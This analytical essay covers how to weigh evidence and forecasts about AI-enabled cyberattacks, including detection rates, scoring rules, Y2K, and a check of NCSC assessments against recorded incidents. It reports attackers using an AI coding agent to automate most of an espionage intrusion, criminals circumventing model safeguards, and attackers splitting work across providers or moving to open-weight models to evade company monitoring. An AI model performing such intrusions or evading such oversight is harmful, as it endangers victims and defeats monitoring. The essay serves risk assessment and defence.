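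The limit is a ceiling on the rate, and two statistical papers warn against treating it as an estimate. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such limits compounds their pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" instead of "conservative", by stating openly what one believed before seeing the data (the prior) and then using the whole range of rates that remain plausible.

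A prior that is meant to be neutral still affects the estimated rate. If every rate between 0 and 100% is equally plausible beforehand, 600 cases with no events give a 95% upper limit of 0.5% and an average estimate of about 0.17%, or about one event in the next 600 cases. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives an upper limit of about 0.3% from the same data.

### Why a trend weakens the rule

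The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. That may be reasonable for an established operation, but last year's record of AI attacks covers last year's models. Even if it correctly shows that those models did little harm, it cannot show that newer models will do little harm.

A public tracker of reported attacks illustrates how quickly such a limit can go out of date. Miessler (2026) announced his tracker in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* and acknowledged that it had missed some attacks and got others wrong. By 17 November 2026, the tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 attacks since 2023 in which attackers had used AI or were credibly suspected of it. The share in which AI carried out all or much of the attack was zero in 2024 (0 of 27), for which the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 10.5%. The share was 16% in 2025 (13 of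 80) and 45% in 2026 (79 of 177).

Chance could explain the difference between 10.5% and 16%, but not between 10.5% and 45%. Part of the increase may come from publishers' greater interest in automated attacks, since the tracker can count only attacks that someone wrote about. Even so, anyone who had treated the 2024 figure as a lasting limit would have been badly wrong within two years.

Suppose the attack rate doubles every five months, roughly the pace that Peters and AISI found for hacking skill. A year contains 2.4 such doublings, so the expected number of attacks grows by a factor of 2^2.4, or about 5.3, each year. If every attack would be recorded, a year with no recorded attacks is compatible, at the 95% level, with up to three expected attacks that year and up to about 16 the next. If only one attack in ten is recorded, these limits rise to 30 and about 160.

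This calculation assumes that attacks increase in proportion to skill, which may be wrong if something other than skill is holding attackers back. The limit for the next year would stay at three if the attack rate did not grow, and would be between eight and nine if the rate doubled every eight months.

The tracker's figures do not show which growth rate is right, because they mix real growth with changes in what researchers look for and publish. The total rose threefold from 2024 to 2025, and at the pace so far, the 2026 total would be about 2.5 times the 2025 total. The number of attacks in which AI did all or much of the work had already risen sixfold by mid-November. An assumed 5.3-fold increase lies between these figures.

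The 16 attacks are also an upper limit and would make a poor forecast. Someone who expected 16 would put the chance of another empty year at less than one in a million. If they had instead considered all attack rates equally plausible before the first empty year, then averaged over the rates that remained plausible after it, they would expect about five attacks and give another empty year a 16% chance. Without any growth, the same method gives a 50% chance, so a growth trend makes another empty year less likely but still quite possible.

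Under the same assumption, three years without an attack are only slightly more informative than one, although they sound much more reassuring. The year before last would have had only 19% as many expected attacks as last year, and the year before that only 4%.

Reporting delays add to the problem because they affect the most recent months, which are the most informative. Check Point Research describes one criminal operation that began in September 2025 but became public only in April 2026. If reports typically took four months to appear, more than half of a year's expected attacks would fall in months not yet covered by any reports.

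### Stating a detection rate

Sceptics are right that a lack of recorded attacks becomes stronger evidence that attacks are rare as monitoring improves. If five attacks are expected, raising the chance of recording each one from 10% to 50% lowers the chance of an empty record from 61% to 8%. AI companies have improved their monitoring. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic used its analysis of the banned accounts to extend its automatic detection. Google compares logs from its Gemini model with evidence from real incidents, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers the misuse of other companies' tools.

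Anyone who explains an empty record by poor detection should therefore say what detection rate they have in mind. For an empty record to have at least a 5% chance, the number of attacks multiplied by the detection rate (m × d) can be no more than about 3. If there were 30 hidden attacks, the detection rate could be at most one in ten. For 300 attacks it could be at most one in a hundred, and for 3,000, one in a thousand. At some point, a rate that low becomes hard to defend. Sceptics who treat an empty record as strong evidence are also assuming a detection rate, in their case a fairly high one.

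One way to estimate d is to combine the routes by which attacks become known. Suppose victims report 15% of attacks, and investigators recognise and publish the use of AI in a fifth of those, so that this route reveals 3% of attacks. Suppose also that AI companies' monitoring independently reveals 40%. Then 58% of attacks escape both routes, d is 42%, and five expected attacks would produce no recorded incidents 12% of the time. If attackers all moved to open-weight models on their own machines, only the first route would remain, and the chance of no recorded incidents would rise to 86%. Only the 15% comes from data, but the example shows how much that chance can depend on a single source of information.

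*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that AI companies' monitoring of their own services is likely to become a weaker source of evidence about attacks. Attackers have reason to leave those services once open-weight models are about as cost-effective or the safeguards become too strict. Some may divide an attack between several companies' models so that no company sees all of it, and the models may get better at hiding evidence of an attack. Biasini describes one attacker who had already switched from a restricted model to an uncensored one. However, commercial models featured heavily in the operations that Check Point Research documented, and attackers will have reason to keep using them while they are clearly better. But operations that used commercial models were also the ones researchers were most likely to discover. It is therefore uncertain whether detection is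 improving overall, even though the companies' own monitoring is improving.

Researchers could measure detection rates instead of assuming them. If two independent sources recorded 100 and 50 attacks, and 10 of the 50 also appeared among the 100, the first source would seem to catch about 20% of attacks. Miessler's tracker can't support this calculation. Although 57 of its 289 incidents have two or more independent publishers, publishers follow up one another's stories, and more of them cover dramatic cases. A more reliable test would have security testers break into consenting companies, some using AI and some not, and see how often investigators could tell which testers had used it. The essay on visibility proposes decoy systems that attract AI attackers, so that researchers could observe the attackers directly.

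Some levels of misuse are also easier to detect than others. Sophos could not identify the attacker in 84% of its data-theft cases, and a thief who copies files and leaves may never be noticed. Victims would almost certainly notice an attack that shut down many hospitals or power stations, though investigators might still fail to recognise AI's part in it. The lack of recorded large-scale harm is therefore fairly strong evidence that little such harm has occurred so far.

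A lack of recorded AI-enabled attacks is much weaker evidence about the coming year than about the past one. If the expected number of attacks last year was 0.1, there was a 90% chance of recording none, even with perfect detection. If that rate doubled every five months, the expected number for the next year would be about 0.5, and the chance of at least one attack would be about 41%.

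## Whether the concern can be proved wrong

People who warn about AI-enabled hacking can explain a year without recorded attacks by saying that nobody noticed the attacks, that they are still to come, or that defenders prevented them. Any of these may be true in a given year, but people can use them to explain every year without recorded attacks, and if attacks do come, the same people can say they were right. A warning with no date, threshold or probability is compatible with anything that might happen, so it gives nobody a reason to expect one outcome over another.

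Probability theory makes this objection more precise. A person's belief today should equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Suppose someone is 50% sure that a threat is real, sees a 30% chance of a recorded attack next year, and would be 80% sure after one. A year without an attack must then lower their belief to about 37%, because 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 37% is about 50%. If they would count an attack as confirmation but ignore a quiet year, they are making an error, even if each reason for ignoring it sounds reasonable.

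Someone whose warnings can never be proved wrong also has little reason not to exaggerate, and their audience cannot tell whether they have good judgement.

### Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a well-known version of this objection in an essay for his investment firm, a16z. He called the position of people who fear catastrophe from AI "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that danger was close. He thought the usual answer was only that nobody could prove the catastrophe wouldn't happen. Guzman (2023) covered the essay in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* on 6 June 2023, the day it appeared.

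Andreessen aimed these questions at the claim that AI might kill everyone, which is unusually hard to test because there are no earlier cases to learn from and nobody would be left to record that the forecast had come true. Forecasts about hacking are much easier to test. Attacks happen every day, range from trivial to very damaging, and many leave records, so forecasters can make predictions, see how they turn out and try again.

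Andreessen largely agreed with the people who worry about AI-enabled hacking. He accepted without reservation that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile states, and his examples of crimes included breaking into the Pentagon. He disagreed about the remedy, preferring existing laws and AI-based defence to restrictions on AI. However, neither his statement about criminals nor his prediction that AI will make the world much safer has a date or threshold, so neither is a testable hypothesis by the standard he set for others.

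Applied to hacking, his demand is therefore a fair request for precision, and it is easier to meet than it is for extinction. It doesn't show that the concern is mistaken, because a vague claim can still be true.

Research on other disputes about AI suggests that precision would help. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On extinction and on jobs, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. Such predictions and causal claims can be tested against events, at least in principle. However, the study did not cover hacking, and people may not give their real reasons on a podcast.

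### Testing a probability

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this standard because a single black swan would refute it. A forecast that gives an attack a 30% chance meets it less easily, since it allows for both outcomes.

The standard reply is that many such forecasts can be tested together. If a forecaster gives 30% to each of 100 independent events, about 30 should happen, and the total would rarely fall below 21 or rise above 39 by chance. A total of 50 would be strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too low. With only ten events, any total from one to six would be unsurprising.

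The forecasted events need to be independent, which is hard to achieve with AI. One unexpected advance can make many forecasts wrong in the same direction, as happened with predictions of hacking scores in 2025 and 2026. A hundred forecasts about the same trend may therefore be only slightly more informative than a handful.

### Turning a worry into a forecast

To test the worry that AI will lead to devastating attacks on hospitals, for example, a forecaster first has to answer five questions. The answers below are invented.

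| What to settle | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | One attack stops at least ten hospitals from admitting emergency patients for 24 hours |
| Level of misuse | AI carried out most of the break-in |
| Source | A public statement by the UK or US government |
| Deadline | Both the attack and the statement come before 1 January 2028 |
| Probability | 20% |

Everything except the probability is a resolution criterion, which the forecaster fixes in advance to prevent arguments about the result later. Without the rule on the level of misuse, an attack would count even if the criminals had only used a chatbot to translate their ransom note. The choice of source also affects the probability. If the forecaster thinks such an attack has a 25% chance of happening, and an 80% chance of leading to a government statement in time if it does happen, the probability should be 20%.

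A forecast with a distant deadline is testable in theory but of little use for years. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Nobody can show before then that such an event will not happen. The experts also gave even odds that the event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 31% by 2035, a forecast that readers can check 15 years earlier.

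One forecasting question shows how much the rules for counting an attack matter. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened in December 2025 and covered critical infrastructure in 19 large countries until 1 July 2026. If an attack disrupted operations, a two-hour service outage or a loss of more than $1 million was enough for it to count. Spying alone did not count. The 67 forecasters ended with a combined probability of 4%, and no such attack happened.

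The question's rule about AI was loose. AI-written phishing messages were enough, and so was credible reporting that called the attack "AI-assisted", so a Yes could have come from an attack in which AI played a small part. The rule about attackers was much stricter and excluded criminals with no link to a state. The actual result, No, is therefore not evidence for or against a concern about ransomware gangs.

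dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) set a much higher threshold for damage in a Metaculus question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely ...*. They asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it about a 1% chance, and it did not happen. This outcome did not refute the forecasters, since they had not expected such a disaster, but it would count against anyone who had said one was likely by then.

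### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The invented forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if the hospital attack happens, and (0.2 − 0)², or 0.04, if it doesn't. The table compares this forecast with other answers to the same question.

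| Stated probability | Score if the attack happens | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 | 0.183 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.520 |

The average in the last column is lowest for the forecaster who states the true chance. Exaggerating or playing down the danger makes the average worse. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on forecasting with AI, notes that it gives forecasters an incentive to be truthful.

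Good scores require two qualities, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose 10 of 100 possible attacks take place. A forecaster who gives every attack a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and scores 0.09. A second forecaster gives ten of the attacks a 50% chance each, and five of them happen. They give the other 90 a 5.6% chance each, and five of those happen too. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but has more resolution, and gets a better score of 0.072.

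The date of a forecast also affects its score. RAND's 4% would score 0.0016, which looks excellent, but it is the last figure before the question closed, when an attack had almost no time left to happen. A forecaster who started with a 20% chance over the whole 194 days, and thought an attack was equally likely at any time, should have been down to 0.8% with a week to go. Scoring forecasts from several fixed dates is fairer. *AIA Forecaster* used five dates for each question, spaced between its opening and resolution.

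Rare disasters cause a more serious problem, because the Brier score needs a very long record to separate a complacent forecaster from an alarmist one. If one forecaster always gives such events a 1% chance and another always gives them 10%, the first scores better by about 0.01 each time nothing happens and worse by 0.17 each time a disaster happens. One disaster therefore cancels the advantage from about 17 questions where nothing happens. If the true chance is 5%, their long-run average scores are nearly the same, at 0.049 and 0.050. No realistic number of questions about catastrophic attacks would show which forecaster was closer to the truth, so a useful test also needs questions about smaller, more frequent events.

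### "Likely", "realistic possibility" and "will increase"

Many official warnings use words instead of numbers. UK intelligence analysts use a fixed set of terms called the probability yardstick, which the British government sets out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Analysts prefer words because most of their judgements do not rest on numerical data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The table adds the Brier scores for the two ends of each term's probability range.

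| Term | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | 1.00 to 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | 0.81 to 0.64 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | 0.56 to 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | 0.20 to 0.06 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
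| Highly likely | About 80–90% | 0.04 to 0.01 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | 0.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

On the yardstick, "realistic possibility" means nearly even odds, but a reader who doesn't know this might take it as a polite way of describing a small risk. Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound its basis is. They can therefore call something highly likely and still have low confidence in that assessment.

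In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity of cyber threats". On the yardstick, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, but the assessment gives no starting figure for frequency or intensity, no minimum increase and no source for the count. If one agency counted 5% more incidents and another counted 5% fewer, nobody could say whether the judgement had been right. Other judgements in the assessment are easier to check. For example, NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027, which at least specifies an event, a date and a probability range.

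Good Judgment Open's *Will the total monetary value of victim losses reported by the FBI's* (2022) shows how to turn a vague prediction that something "will increase" into one that can be proved wrong. The FBI had recorded $6.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2021, and forecasters had to say whether the 2022 total would reach $9.0 billion, a rise of about 30%. The source for the total was the FBI's own annual report. The total was $10.3 billion, so the answer was yes.

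A test can give a clear result without measuring the effect of AI. Losses rose 49% in 2022, but chatbots can hardly explain that, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of the year. The rise would still have seemed to confirm a 2021 prediction that AI would soon drive up cybercrime.

The best baseline is therefore the existing trend, not last year's figure. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, to nearly $21 billion, which is growth of about 27% a year. At that rate they would reach about $43 billion in 2028 and $87 billion in 2031. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in May and June 2026 gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress:

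| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Past growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25bn | $31bn | $27bn |
| 2028 | $35bn | $50bn | $43bn |
| 2031 | $46bn | $70bn | $87bn |

Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected losses in 2031 to be below the simple extrapolation. If losses doubled by 2031, crime would be growing more slowly than before, so the doubling would be poor evidence that AI had made things worse.

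### Warnings that lead people to prevent the event

Precise rules don't help much if a warning leads people to prevent what it predicted. The standard example is the Y2K computer bug. Many programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. During the 1990s, experts warned that systems worldwide might fail at the same time. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300–500 billion on repairs, and the faults that occurred on 1 January 2000 were mostly minor.

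On one reading, the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the spending had been necessary. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's preparations, agreed in the interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), where he took the quiet New Year as a sign that the work had succeeded, not that the problem had been minor.

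The strongest evidence for this reading comes from faults that engineers found in time. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes a test at a Swedish nuclear plant in which staff set the computers forward to January 2000 and the reactor shut down. Some faults were not fixed in time and caused harm. A system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

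On the other reading, most of the money was wasted. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that countries and small firms that had done little to prepare fared almost as well as those that had done a great deal. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and some advisers told travellers to stay away, yet Italy had no serious trouble. Quiggin also pointed out that officials who recommended a full programme of repairs ran no risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

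Defenders of the repairs reply that those who had not prepared benefited from other people's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes that software makers released their patches worldwide. Thomas adds that better tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents, so late starters could catch up. Quiggin answered that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that engineers had to check vast numbers of devices individually. He also asked why Australia had not waited, as Italy did.

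Italy is a weak comparison, however. Thomas quotes figures that put its Y2K spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. The figures are rough, but a country that spent half as much for its size was still partly prepared. Italy's experience suggests that the second half of the American spending achieved little, but it can't show what would have happened with no repairs at all.

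Better evidence against the worst fears was available before 1 January 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, when many systems began to handle dates in 2000, but Quiggin notes that nobody reported a failure in a critical system that year. Small faults were common, though, and over 70% of companies in one survey had experienced them. In late 1999, tests on embedded chips (the small processors inside equipment) suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Earlier projections had been 2–3%, at least 2,000 times as high.

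The bug was therefore real and worth fixing in systems that people depended on, but by the end of 1999 there was no longer a good case for checking every device. The two sides are closer to this view than their conclusions suggest. Thomas, who had led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, accepts that suppliers, consultants and others had exaggerated the threat to some extent. Quiggin, who had publicly doubted the threat in 1999, accepted that critical systems needed vigorous repair. Both were judging their own past advice. Quiggin observes in a later essay, *Y2K*, that hardly anyone has changed their mind in 25 years.

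### Forecasts that still work when people take precautions

One remedy is to forecast what will happen if nobody acts. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or did not change. Because of that condition, the judgement would not be unfairly counted as wrong if defences improved, but nobody could test it either.

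Paired forecasts solve part of this problem. A forecaster might give the hospital attack a 30% chance if fewer than half of hospitals install a certain protection by mid-2027, and 10% if more than half do. One of the forecasts can then be scored whichever condition holds. The forecaster has to set the threshold as a number in advance, or they could decide after a year without an attack that hospitals had done enough to explain it. The British government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* include a similar but more general standard, that analysts should understand what it means for a judgement if its assumptions prove wrong.

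Forecasters can also make a prediction conditional on what AI can do. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the chance that at least one worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available, though the sample was small, so this figure is rough. If the capability does not become widely available, a year without such a worm would not test the higher estimate. The forecast is still informative because it separates disagreement about whether the capability will become widely available from disagreement about how much damage would follow.

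Another remedy is to compare protected targets with unprotected ones. Suppose 1,000 companies install a new defence and 1,000 similar companies do not. If attackers break into 10 of the first group and 40 of the second, the defence probably prevented about 30 break-ins. If the numbers are 10 and 11, the defence can't explain why there were so few break-ins. And if there are none in either group, the people who predicted a wave of attacks cannot credit the defence for the lack of attacks, because half of the companies did not have it.

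Such comparisons are harder with hackers than with a software bug, because hackers can switch from protected companies to unprotected ones, which would make the defence look better for society than it is. But if protected companies warn everyone else about new attacks, the unprotected group becomes safer and the defence looks less useful than it is. Companies that install defences early may also differ from the rest in other ways. Choosing at random which companies get a new defence first would deal with this last problem, but not the other two.

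The quickest remedy is to test the steps leading up to a disaster. The argument predicts that models will improve, that attackers will get access to them and use them for more of their work, and that the damage will then grow. Each step should become visible before the next, much as Y2K faults should have started in 1999. One early prediction of this kind, that OpenAI would give an AI system a "Medium" cybersecurity rating, came true in 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*. That supports the step about capability but does not test the later ones. A failure at an early step would have been more informative, because the rest of the argument depends on it.

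### Observations that would count against the concern

Recorded cases have settled whether attackers use AI and whether AI can do most of the work in a break-in, so no future observation is likely to overturn those claims. The prediction of large-scale harm is still open. Several findings would count against it:

- The length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete stops growing for two years, on new tasks that nobody has published.
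- Models continue to fail on cyber ranges with active defenders, even as they get better at undefended ones.
- A randomised trial large enough to detect a moderate gain finds that the newest AI agents give attackers no uplift.
- Investigators get measurably better at recognising AI's part in an attack but do not find more attacks in which it mattered.
- Open-weight models catch up with the systems that caused the most alarm, and two years later damage to poorly protected organisations is still no higher than the earlier trend would predict.

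The last of these would be the most damaging to the argument, because it would mean that capable models had become available without the predicted harm. Prevention would not explain this well, since the organisations in question had few protections. A stall in test scores would be less decisive, because today's models may already be capable enough to cause serious damage once more attackers learn to use them. A month with few attacks, or a single failed forecast, would be only weak evidence against the concern.

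The claim that the worry is overblown also needs to be specific enough to be proved wrong. According to Koçak and colleagues' summary, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable, partly because countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. His examples did not include hacking, but sceptics about hacking often make the same kind of claim. Like a vague warning, it is hard to test, because it does not specify whose estimate is too high, how soon the countermeasures will arrive or how much damage would be unmanageable. After a serious attack, a sceptic could say that human hackers would have done it anyway, that the victim had neglected its security, or that society coped.

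A sceptic can close these gaps by answering the same questions as everyone else. They might predict that losses reported to the FBI for 2028 will be less than $43 billion, the figure that past growth alone would produce. They might give the invented hospital attack a 2% chance, where the worried forecaster gave it 20%. If no such attack happens by the end of 2027, the sceptic scores 0.0004 and the worried forecaster 0.04. If one does, the sceptic scores 0.96 and the worried forecaster 0.64.

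The sceptic gives a 98% chance that a period passes without the attack, and the worried forecaster gives 80%. Someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely to be right should therefore raise their trust in the sceptic only from 50% to 55% if the attack doesn't happen. If it does happen, they should lower that trust to 9%, because the worried forecaster considered the attack ten times as likely as the sceptic did.

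## How predictions of AI-assisted attacks compare with the record

The NCSC has published predictions about AI-enabled attacks rather than test scores. Its January 2024 assessment covers the following two years, and its May 2025 assessment covers the period to 2027. Both express likelihood in the terms of the probability yardstick, and both can be checked against attacks that became public later.

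The predictions are expert judgements, not extrapolations from a trend line. NCSC analysts based them on classified intelligence, academic research, public sources and information from companies. If the predictions proved accurate, that would show that well-informed people could anticipate attacks before they were on record, but not that someone with only benchmark scores could have done the same.

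### The assessment of January 2024

The NCSC estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states and organised crime | Less-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
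| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malware and other tools | Realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving inside the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The pattern fits what chatbots could do at the time. They could write fluent messages, which helps an attacker deceive staff, and summarise large amounts of text, which helps in sorting stolen files. The agency expected the technical work between those steps, such as finding vulnerabilities and moving from one machine to the next, to "continue to rely on human expertise" in the near term.

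The agency judged that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025 and that sophisticated uses were highly likely to remain limited to attackers with expertise, money and good training data. It included data because it assumed that an attacker would need to train a model on malware, and it saw only a realistic possibility that even highly capable states had large enough collections.

The judgements all depended on the assumption that no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur in the two years. The assessment's glossary defines this as a system with a transformative impact on society, and gives as an example AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Hacking scores rose faster after companies began releasing reasoning models in late 2024, but the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 fell short of that definition. It is therefore fair to score the judgements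 as written, rather than excuse errors by saying the assumption failed.

### The assessment of May 2025

Sixteen months later, the NCSC judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI's help in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It did not repeat the assumption about breakthroughs, and it warned that "Technical surprise is likely."

The assessment judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. It also judged that AI would be highly likely to increase the volume and impact of intrusions, more by improving known methods than by creating new ones.

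The agency also predicted, more specifically, that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on available AI models and on commercial tools for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The skilled criminals would then offer the results to other criminals as a service.

### Attacks on record since November 2025

The main public reports differ in how much of the work AI did and in how much they reveal about the victims.

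| Made public | Attackers | Scale | Level of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | About 30 organisations targeted | Largely automated intrusion |
| June 2026 | Users of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned | Number of victims unknown | Mostly assistance |
| October 2026 | Not publicly identified | The European Commission | At least assistance |
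| November 2026 | Several groups, according to the NCSC | Organisations in multiple sectors | At least assistance, probably some largely automated intrusions |

The first case is the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the campaign targeted technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that Anthropic attributed it to the Chinese state with "high confidence". Anthropic estimated that its Claude Code product had automated 80–90% of the work. Some of the attacks succeeded, and Guru and colleagues at Anthropic later wrote that the attackers had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

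Their June 2026 study of banned accounts shows how unusual that campaign was. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The espionage group scored 100, and the average account scored 46.8.

The same study found that in the second half of the year it covered, the users asked for less help with building tools and writing phishing messages and more help with work inside networks they had already entered. Some of these users had low or medium skill. Better detection may explain part of this shift too.

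The European Commission incident became known in October 2026. Martin writes that the attackers reportedly used a framework, a program that lets an AI model run hacking tools by itself. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same framework.

In November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a marked rise since September in attacks that used such frameworks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the incidents caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold that people or AI agents could use later. Incidents that left a foothold could become more serious after the victim first reports them, so the damage known in November may be incomplete.

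This record should also exclude the accidents in the summer of 2026, when models under test reached real systems, and serious attacks with no reported link to AI. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) mentions two such attacks, one on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people and one on refrigeration in French supermarkets in October 2026. Counting such cases because they happened in the age of AI would overstate the harm from AI.

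### Doubts about the espionage campaign

Security researchers immediately criticised Anthropic's report. Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont objected that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, did not believe the attackers had got the models to do what nobody else could. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts also disagreed about how autonomous the operation was.

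The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that they are powerful and that it catches misuse. But it also had to admit that a hostile group had used its product to break into governments. A possible motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that the account is false.

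The missing traces are a more serious problem because outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for the number of targets, the attackers' identity and the degree of automation. Few people dispute that attackers used Claude. The 80–90% figure is less certain, because only Anthropic saw the full activity and there is no standard way to measure what share of an attack was automated.

The share of the work that people still had to do affects how much the attackers gained. If it was 10–20%, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. If it was half, they could run only twice as many, and the campaign would look more like assistance than a largely automated intrusion. In that case, the first recorded largely automated intrusion might date from 2026.

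Some critics also argued that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, and that they did little that hacking tools had not done for decades. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises these objections. The first objection was out of date within months. In 2026, RAND researchers gave Claude Code multi-step practice attacks, and it solved them all with almost no help. This result makes Anthropic's account more plausible but does not prove it, because the models were newer and the targets were exercises.

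The second objection is probably right about the methods, since the attackers used common open-source tools. The NCSC had predicted something similar six months earlier, that AI would improve known methods. A reader can therefore accept the objection and still count the campaign as evidence for the NCSC's forecast.

### How the judgements turned out

The table gives a verdict on the main judgements as of early December 2026.

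| Date | Judgement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Advanced uses of AI are unlikely before 2025 | Borne out |
| January 2024 | AI will give little or no help with moving inside networks | Borne out for most attackers, probably wrong for at least one |
| January 2024 | AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Unscoreable |
| January 2024, repeated in May 2025 | The most advanced uses require good training data | Wrong |
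| May 2025 | AI will mainly improve known methods to 2027 | Borne out so far |
| May 2025 | Criminals will turn available models and security-testing tools to their own use | Borne out |
| May 2025 | Skilled attackers will use automation to scale up and avoid detection by 2027 | Borne out on scale, open on detection |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Open |

**Advanced uses before 2025.** Nobody has publicly documented a largely automated intrusion from 2024, so the judgement fits the public record. But it was easy to get right, because it covered only 11 months and anyone who expected nothing to happen would have been right too. Anthropic announced the espionage campaign in mid-November 2025, ten and a half months after the deadline, so a reader who took the judgement as lasting reassurance would have been mistaken.

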